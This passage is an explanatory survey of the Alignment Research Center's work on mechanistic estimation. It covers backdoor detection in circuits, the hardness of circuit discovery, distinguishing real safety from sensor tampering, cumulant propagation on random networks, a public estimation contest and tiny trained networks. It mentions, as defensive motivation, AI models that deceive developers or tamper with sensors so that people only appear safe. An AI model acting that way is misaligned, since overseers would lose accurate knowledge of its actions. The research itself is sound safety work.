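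Circuits that take |θ| bits to describe have a VC dimension of at most |θ|, since there are at most 2^|θ| of them. A defender with unlimited computing power therefore has enough information to catch any backdoor that affects much less than one input in |θ|. But the paper also proves, under cryptographic assumptions that include indistinguishability obfuscation, that no polynomial-time defender can catch such backdoors in all circuits of polynomial size.

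The results for simpler functions are more encouraging. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, the class also has an efficient defender, and so do some classes that can't be learned efficiently. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, the defence takes only as long as evaluating one tree if all inputs are equally likely. The paper describes this defence as "mechanistic" because it uses the structure of the tree instead of learning from examples.

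In the game, however, the attacker can choose any circuit in the class, and the defender never sees how the attacker built it. The negative result is therefore only weak evidence about networks produced by ordinary training, and it does not cover a defender who saw the circuit being built.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

Complexity theorists have also studied the search for explanations in networks that nobody has tried to disguise. In interpretability, a "circuit" usually means a subset of a network's neurons and connections that accounts for some behaviour. The number of candidates grows very quickly. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 3 × 10⁴¹ subsets of 20 neurons.

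*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of the problem for multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of layered network. One version is to find the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output on a single input, and a harder one is to find the smallest that does so on every input. Others are to find a small set of neurons that we could remove or overwrite to change the output. Many of these versions are intractable in the worst case, and many stay intractable even if we limit features such as the network's depth or accept an approximate answer. Less demanding versions can be tractable, such as finding a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it needs.

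Even checking that a proposed circuit matches a network on every input can be as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. A network might output 1 for inputs that solve the puzzle and 0 for all others. An empty circuit that always outputs 0 matches this network on every input if and only if the puzzle has no solution. The property P(C) in ARC's conjecture is similarly hard to check.

Work on the problem has continued. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) is about proving that complexity is unnecessary, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about finding circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

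These results are weaker evidence against ARC than they might appear. Worst-case hardness means that no efficient method works for every network, including networks built to encode logic puzzles, but gradient descent may never produce networks like those. Finding the best parameters for even a tiny network is also intractable in the worst case, but developers can still train enormous networks because good parameters are enough.

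ARC's goal is also different. The hard problems mostly involve finding the smallest circuit, or one below a certain size, whereas ARC allows π to be as large as the network. Finding a circuit of that size is trivial, because the whole network reproduces its own behaviour. (ARC wouldn't count this as an explanation, since it gives the estimator no information beyond θ.) The choice of goal matters a lot for decision trees. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) proves that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always find the smallest set of input features that makes a tree's answer sufficiently probable. But ARC's defence against backdoors in decision trees takes a single evaluation.

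ARC still cares more about worst cases than most researchers do, because it wants methods that would work even on a model that training has pushed towards deceiving its developers. It therefore can't assume that trained networks are easy to explain.

### What an observer of training could learn

ARC accepts that if an adversary could obfuscate a model's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. It therefore proposes watching training and recording new structure as gradient descent adds it to the weights. In ARC's examples, a model might learn that certain compounds make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer, or that a certain kind of Go position calls for a certain kind of move. Whenever the model learns such a fact, the explaining algorithm should add it to π. If the model later formed a harmful plan based on science unknown to humans, the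 estimate of the risk of catastrophe would take that science into account.

Train-and-explain can handle the most obvious attack, in which T trains an ordinary network and obfuscates it as the last step. E has the seed, so it can recover both the original network and the exact obfuscation. It can then explain the original network and add a record of the last step.

Obfuscation before training began is a much harder problem. Suppose a developer starts from weights that somebody else obfuscated and trains them a little further. The conjecture could still be true, because for this T there is an explaining algorithm E with the original program written into it. But the developer can't write that E without knowing the original program, so train-and-explain doesn't make the explanation findable, as it was supposed to. Training on data that another model produced might cause similar trouble. ARC's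 approach therefore looks most promising for a developer who trains a network from random starting values and sees every step.

In that case the record is complete, because the seed, the data and the training algorithm determine everything, but it may still be unusable. Each step of gradient descent moves every parameter slightly to lower the loss on a few examples, and nothing in the step shows what the network has learned. A full record is a long series of networks, all about as unreadable as the final one, and the network may learn a single fact over many thousands of steps.

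The best evidence for a usable record comes from a very simple case, a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. The final neuron adds up the outputs of the hidden neurons, and training changes only the weights in that sum. ARC wants π to contain coefficients that describe the sum as a polynomial in the inputs. Each coefficient is a sum with the same weights, so when gradient descent changes a weight, the coefficients change in proportion. ARC said in 2025 that it believed an explaining algorithm could learn these coefficients alongside training, but it hadn't proved this. When both layers are trained, the coefficients can't be updated this simply, because a change to the first layer changes the outputs that the second layer adds up.

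For more general programs, ARC is less confident. Its compression route to the matching sampling principle would require E to find an efficient compression of θ during training, and the researcher who proposed the route says it is unclear whether there would be enough time. ARC also suspects a deeper connection that it doesn't fully understand: the best description of a network's structure may be a set of short programs that could recreate the network, and watching training may be the only reliable way to get them.

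A network could also do some of its learning after training. Suppose gradient descent produces a network that, each time it runs, tries many strategies and acts on the best one. The training record shows how the network learned to search, but not what it will find on a new input. The strategy it finds might be as hard to understand as anything gradient descent produces.

One response is to treat the inner search as another training process and run a second explaining algorithm alongside it. The estimator is allowed about as much time as the network takes, so this could be fast enough if explaining a search takes only a fixed multiple of the search's own time. But a search may contain further searches, and if each level doubles the time, ten levels make the estimator about a thousand times slower than the network. The estimator also has to recognise that a search is going on, which is hard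 if the search doesn't look like any familiar algorithm. The most general form of the matching sampling principle, which covers all programs, implies that some estimator can handle these inner searches, but nobody has shown how it would work.

### Telling good actions from bad

If explanations are too hard to find, alignment may have a more basic problem. In his 2022 post for ARC, Christiano compares two conjectures about distinguishing good actions from bad ones. Good actions are those a model predicts will keep people safe, and bad actions are those it predicts will tamper with the sensors so that people only appear safe. The first conjecture is that we can efficiently find explanations specific enough to distinguish the two. The second is that we can efficiently find a discriminator, meaning any algorithm that tells them apart, whether or not it explains anything.

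A specific enough explanation, together with a quick way to check whether it applies to a given action, would be a discriminator. So if no efficient discriminator exists, ARC's plan fails, and so do many other plans. Even with every example labelled correctly, we couldn't train a model to report tampering, because there would be no efficient algorithm for it to learn. Christiano says that in a deep sense, such a model wouldn't "know" that it was tampering with the sensors.

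The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes its hardest test case from number theory. To test whether a number n is prime, the Fermat test picks a random number a below n and checks whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Primes always pass. Most other numbers soon fail. For example, 341 (11 × 31) passes for a = 2 but fails for a = 3. A few numbers that aren't prime, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17), and there are only seven below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes.

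In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a camera showing a smiling face. Primes correspond to a person really being there, and Carmichael numbers correspond to tampering. The difference hardly matters for random numbers. But if we ask an AI for a large number that passes the test and also has a property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, we might get a Carmichael number.

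561 passes because it has no repeated prime factors and, for each prime factor p, p − 1 (2, 10 or 16) divides 560. Every Carmichael number n and every prime n meets the same condition, with n − 1 in place of 560. To see which kind of number we have, we would look at its prime factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find those for large numbers. So a short, correct explanation of why both kinds pass doesn't necessarily give us a quick way to tell them apart.

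The Rabin–Miller test avoids the Fermat test's blind spot by starting with a^(n−1), repeatedly halving the exponent, and checking each remainder. For a = 2 and n = 561, the remainder is 1 for 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰, but 67 for 2¹⁴⁰. If n were prime, the first remainder other than 1 would be n − 1, or 560, so 561 isn't prime. But mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they found efficient tests without this blind spot, and there is no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into one of these automatically. Christiano can imagine gradient descent learning the Fermat test in a world where no available method finds a better one.

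He would be reassured if a better test could be described as a modification of the Fermat test, using fewer extra parameters than the Fermat test itself has. The description might do this by marking the parts to randomise. By the counting argument he used for explanations, finding the discriminator should then be no harder than finding the original test. This still wouldn't settle the matter, because one of the two might be much easier to learn by gradient descent.

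When he wrote the post, Christiano knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to distinguish them. He still put the chance at only about 20 per cent that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. It would be a striking claim about all circuits, and it is hard to look for counterexamples before anyone has defined "distinct mechanism". If the claim is false, one of his fallback plans is to make sensors so robust that a model can fool them only through deliberate tampering, and then to argue that a model that tampers deliberately can also detect that it is doing so.

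## What has been explained so far: random networks and small trained ones

Most of ARC's progress so far concerns untrained networks. Their weights are random, so they have no learned structure to describe and π is empty. These results test whether an estimator that presumes independence by default can match sampling. ARC needs such an estimator before the length of π matters. Only trained networks can show how long π has to be, and ARC has studied only very small or very simple ones.

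### Random half-spaces

In 2025, ARC began with a problem in geometry. A vector v divides space into two halves, depending on whether the dot product of v with a point x is positive or negative. Given k random vectors in n dimensions, we want the probability that a random x lies on the positive side of all of them. This is also the probability that a one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros, if its weights are the same vectors with their signs flipped. ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged.

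If the k conditions were unrelated, the probability would be 1/2^k. But if two vectors point in similar directions, an x on the positive side of one is more likely to be on the positive side of the other. ARC's estimator therefore takes the vectors one at a time and keeps a running approximation to the function that is 1 if x has met every condition so far and 0 otherwise. It starts with the constant 1. At each step, it multiplies the approximation by the next condition and replaces the result with the polynomial of limited degree that has the smallest average squared error. It then calculates the exact average of the last polynomial and uses that as its estimate of the probability.

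Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, which is typical in 100 dimensions, and we want the probability that a random point x has a positive dot product with both. We can take x to be normally distributed, since only its direction matters. A polynomial of degree 0 captures only that half of all points have a positive dot product with the first vector, so the estimate is 1/4. A polynomial of degree 1 also captures the first vector's direction, and the estimate becomes 1/4 + 0.1/(2π), or 0.26592. The true probability is 0.26594. Sampling would typically need more than 200 million random points to get this close.

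The degree d depends on the precision we want. ARC uses the largest d for which n^d is at most 1/ε², the number of samples the estimator has to match. To match a million samples in 100 dimensions, d is 3, and the polynomial has about 177,000 coefficients. Finding it by ordinary regression would take about 1/ε⁴ steps, a trillion in this case, which is far too slow. ARC reduced the time to nearly 1/ε² per vector by building the polynomials out of Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials that are uncorrelated when the input is normally distributed.

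The same approach works for the permanent of a random matrix of +1s and −1s, and for the probability that a random logic formula is true. ARC has since described these as problems about the average of a random product. But the method relies on the randomness being symmetric. If the vectors are more likely to point in some directions than in others, ARC can handle only certain cases. It also hasn't solved the problem for vectors chosen by a learning algorithm, and doesn't know whether the estimator would still work there without an explanation.

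### Cumulant propagation

For networks with several layers, ARC uses cumulants. A cumulant measures how a group of quantities are related beyond what we would expect from the smaller groups within it. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X, and the second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y. For three quantities, the average of the product splits into

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z),

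where the last term is the third-order cumulant. For example, let X and Y be two coin tosses, each +1 or −1, and let Z be X times Y. The means and covariances are all 0, so no two of these quantities seem related, but XYZ is always 1. The third-order cumulant is therefore 1. If quantities follow a joint bell curve, all their cumulants above the second order are 0, so the higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from that shape.

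Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the network's inputs. In ARC's problem, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, so we know all their cumulants exactly. It then calculates the cumulants after each operation in the network, until it reaches the mean of the output.

Each layer first forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values. The cumulants of these sums are easy to compute because they follow from the cumulants of the terms. For example, if A = 2X + 3Y, then κ(A, Z) = 2κ(X, Z) + 3κ(Y, Z).

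The layer then applies its activation function to each sum. ReLU has no such simple rule, but sums and products do, so the estimator replaces ReLU with a polynomial. It chooses the one with the smallest average squared error, on the assumption that the sum z is normally distributed with the mean and variance just calculated. For a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the best quadratic is

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

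These are the first three terms of an infinite series, the Hermite expansion of ReLU. In a layer of 256 neurons, two of these sums typically have a correlation of about 0.06, and the later terms depend on higher powers of it, so the quadratic alone gives the covariance of the two outputs to within about 1 part in 150,000. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, where the correlation and all its powers are 1. The quadratic therefore makes the variance about 3 per cent too low, and widening the network doesn't reduce this error.

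In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle separately the cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron.) They expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. When they track only means and covariances, for example, this lets them calculate the variances of normally distributed neurons exactly. If the highest order they track is odd, they also keep one number that sums up part of the next order. When they left out both corrections, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

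The estimator can't keep cumulants of every order, because a layer of n neurons has about n^k cumulants of order k. In its 2025 sketch, ARC kept cumulants up to order d, where d is the largest integer for which n^d is less than 1/ε². With 256 neurons per layer, keeping cumulants up to the second order is enough to match the accuracy of 100,000 samples, and keeping them up to the third is enough to match 20 million, if the networks are wide enough for the theory to apply.

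The third-order cumulants alone far outnumber the weights, but π doesn't need to include any of these cumulants because, in a random network, the estimator can calculate them from the weights as it runs. This works because the weights are unrelated to one another, which may not be true after training.

### How well it works on wide networks

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, all of width n. The weights are independent and normally distributed with variance 2/n, a common choice for starting values in training, and the activation functions are polynomials. They think they could extend the proofs to other activation functions, such as ReLU.

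The first theorem covers any tolerance ε that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. As n grows, the estimator has an average squared error of O(ε²) and runs in time O(n²/ε²). Sampling achieves the same error in the same time, up to constant factors, because one run of the network takes about n² steps. So the estimator matches sampling even though π is empty. The second theorem applies only at higher precision, when ε² is at most some fixed multiple of 1/n². Storing the cumulants more compactly then reduces the time to O(n/ε²), which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

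Both theorems average the error over random weights, so the estimator can still fail badly on unusual networks. But it uses the weights of one particular network, whereas much of the existing theory of random networks describes averages over all possible weights. Those averages would be useless here because the final weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the average output over all networks is 0, regardless of the average output of the network we have.

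The researchers tested the estimator on ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256, using five sets of random weights for each configuration. To get the true averages, they ran about 17 billion random inputs through the networks. They compared the estimator with sampling that used the same number of arithmetic operations.

At width 256, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and roughly 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling only by a factor of 1 to 10. The advantage is so far in the amount of arithmetic, not in running time, because minor operations that hardly affect the arithmetic count take up most of the running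 time in the current code. Wu and colleagues expect more programming work to fix this.

The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers replaced the final ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a small probability. The estimator used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was under 30 per cent for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, for which 5,695 samples would nearly always give an estimate of 0. It continued to beat every other method they tried until the probability was close to 1 in 57 million. ARC wants this kind of advantage for catastrophic outputs. However, the events in this experiment are rare only because a random sum seldom gets that high, so it doesn't test events that are rare because of learned structure, such as a hidden trigger in a trained network.

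The researchers also used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, without running any inputs through either network. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the smaller network stopped being random.

Depth is the method's main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for a network with L hidden layers of width n and cumulants up to order K, the squared error relative to the variance of the output is at most (L/n)^K times a constant that depends only on K. If so, depth matters relative to width, and the method could fail on a network that is both narrow and deep. Nobody knows whether any mechanistic estimator can match sampling when depth grows without limit, or when width is fixed and the required precision keeps increasing.

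### A public contest on deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC opened the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to find better methods. ARC acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper, so even the first step, handling random networks, "remains incomplete". It was very confident that significant improvements were possible.

AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, gives each entry the weights of random ReLU networks and a fixed arithmetic budget for each network. The entry must estimate the average value of every neuron in the final layer and can use any method, including sampling. The score is the mean squared error, multiplied by a factor that rewards entries for using less than the full budget. For the final ranking, AIcrowd runs each team's chosen entry again on networks that nobody has seen.

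The warm-up round used eight-layer networks of width 256. Its leading entries appeared to be variants of ARC's third-order method, combined with small trained networks that corrected the estimates. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase in depth to 32 layers and $50,000 in prizes. The compute budget also grew fourfold, so it was still enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of a network.

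This time sampling did better. The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of it, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The ranking on new networks wasn't ready when Phase 2 opened, so this isn't a final result.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), which the participant jamesrahenry compiled with the help of a language model, covers only the write-ups that participants chose to publish, and the entries at the top of the public ranking published nothing. One participant found that the gain from using ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32 layers, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory at 32 layers on a machine with 122 gigabytes. For the simpler methods that track only means and variances, the census attributes the problem to small errors in the mean,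 which add up across layers because they neither shrink nor grow along the way.

In one of the published entries, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran each network on a fixed set of inputs (66,048, according to the census), spaced evenly enough to give exact averages for any polynomial up to degree five. The mean squared error was about 2.7 times smaller than the reference figure for ordinary sampling, and the score, which also rewards unused budget, was 4.2 times smaller. The method uses no randomness and was the same for every network, but it arguably isn't mechanistic by ARC's rule, because it relies on the chosen inputs to represent all the others.

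Some participants combined the two approaches. One team used propagation to calculate the averages at the sixth layer, compared them with the averages in a random sample, and used the difference to correct the sample's estimate for the final layer. This reduced the error by a factor of 2.39, so analysing the weights still helped with a network too deep for that analysis to work by itself.

For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make cumulant propagation more competitive. This lowers L/n, the ratio of depth to width in the conjectured error, from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64, the same as in ARC's experiments with four layers. The organisers still expect the depth to be a challenge. Phase 2 has $100,000 in prizes and a deadline of 17 October 2026. One prize in each phase is for the most useful idea instead of the best score. ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution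 prize guidelines* that it is most interested in mechanistic methods for this prize.

Phase 1 doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because a better mechanistic method may exist, and ARC strongly expects the best possible one to avoid sampling. But if sampling continues to do better on deep random networks, ARC couldn't attribute this to a missing explanation, because these networks have no learned structure to explain. The default assumptions themselves would be inadequate, and a longer π wouldn't obviously help.

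### A trained second layer

Much less has been explained about trained networks than about random ones. A researcher at ARC said in 2026 that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", referring to problems where the estimator needs advice about structure.

Wu and colleagues suggest extending their method by treating a trained network's weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected, and a random part. Cumulant propagation would handle the random part, and an explanation would describe the structured part. They leave the details to future work, but expect that separating the two parts would probably require the record of training.

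The case closest to this is ARC's two-layer network with a random first layer and a trained second layer. It has n₀ inputs and a very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons. Only the second layer's weights, v, count as θ. Each hidden neuron has one such weight, so |θ| = n₁. The estimator has to match sampling for every possible v, on average over the random first layer.

Cumulant propagation isn't enough for trained networks. In a random network, the low-order cumulants are usually the largest, so the estimator can safely drop the others. But training could set v so that the low-order contributions of the hidden neurons cancel out, and the network's behaviour would then depend mainly on the terms the estimator drops.

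π supplies the coefficients of the polynomial that describes the weighted sum of the hidden neurons. The coefficients of the degree-d terms form a table, or tensor, with n₀^d entries. One can calculate all the cumulants of the sum from these tensors, and then calculate the average output from the cumulants.

Suppose there are 10 inputs and 100,000 hidden neurons. The tensors of degrees one to four have 11,110 entries in total, about a ninth of |θ|. The tensor of degree five adds another 100,000, which a limit of O(|θ|) still allows, but the tensor of degree six has a million. ARC finds that π can hold all the tensors the estimator needs as long as 1/ε² is less than n₁. In this example, the estimator can therefore match sampling with up to about 100,000 samples. This result covers only part of the full matching sampling principle, which requires one π to work for every level of precision.

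The tensors depend on the first layer's random weights as well as on v. In the main version of the principle, those weights would be the context, and π would have to be ready before they were drawn. Supplying tensors for a particular network fits the train-and-explain version better, because its explaining algorithm sees the whole network.

The remaining problem is to calculate the cumulants from the tensors. Each cumulant is an infinite sum, and each term multiplies several copies of the tensors in a different arrangement. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the number of inputs, there is enough time to add up the important terms by brute force. For a layer that is merely large, ARC needs a faster way to calculate the terms and recognise which are small enough to ignore. It reported substantial progress in 2025 but no complete solution.

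This is ARC's clearest example of a trained network whose explanation has a definite size, and the explanation fits within the limit. It fits partly because the network has only one layer of trained weights, so everything it has learned is in a single weighted sum, which a table of coefficients can describe. We don't yet know whether the estimator can use the proposed explanation in the time allowed, because nobody has found a fast enough way to calculate the cumulants.

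### Very small trained networks

ARC's AlgZoo is a collection of fully trained but tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. The researchers have spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

These networks read one number at a time. At each step, every hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the new number and the previous values of all the hidden neurons, then applies ReLU. After the last step, the network computes a score for each position from the hidden neurons and picks the position with the highest score. A network with d hidden neurons and n numbers in the sequence has d + d² + nd parameters. ARC has analysed three of these networks in detail.

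| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Complete, about 40 bits |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling, and may be nearly complete |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no good estimate of accuracy |

The 40-bit explanation of the ten-parameter network goes through six regions of possible inputs. It takes a handful of operations to give the network's accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match that. The explanation also gave the researchers enough insight to choose ten weights by hand that make the network right every time.

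For the network with 32 parameters, ARC already considered it inadequate to check every region separately. The researchers found approximate symmetries in the network, which let them treat several regions as one. They produced two estimates of the accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. To make sure the estimates weren't close by luck, they added random noise to the weights many times and measured the average error over the altered networks. The method roughly matched sampling. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but they are less sure than they are about the smaller one. Again they could build a better network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99 per cent.

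The 432-parameter network has far too many regions to check, so the researchers looked instead for neurons with a recognisable function. They found that the values of neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.9, the two neurons hold 0 and 0.5 after the first number, 0.5 and 0.7 after the second, and 1.2 and 0 after the third.

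Three more neurons build on this pair. Neurons 1 and 6 each hold the largest number so far, excluding one recent position, minus the latest number. These quantities help find the second-largest number, which becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. The researchers extended this idea to all ten positions and designed a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate. It uses 22 hidden neurons, compared with 16 in the trained network.

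The analysis stalled at the other 11 neurons in the trained network. Most of them have many connections, and the researchers couldn't match them to neurons in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the first five are also only approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. As a result, the analysis doesn't give an accurate figure for how often the trained network is right, or explain why it is right 95.3 per cent of the time rather than 99. Testing the network on ten thousand random sequences would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

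Failure to find an explanation here is not evidence that every explanation is longer than 432 parameters. The successes on smaller networks are also limited evidence, because people found the explanations by hand and used different reasoning for each network. The same is true of Gabriel Wu's max-of-K estimate for a trained transformer. The matching sampling principle requires a single estimator for all networks of a given design. ARC describes its analysis of these networks as a warm-up for an automatic method, which it doesn't yet have.

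ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on the 432-parameter network. It expects this to require combining the analysis of individual neurons with the region-by-region method, mostly by algorithm. ARC would consider success on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, a major research breakthrough.
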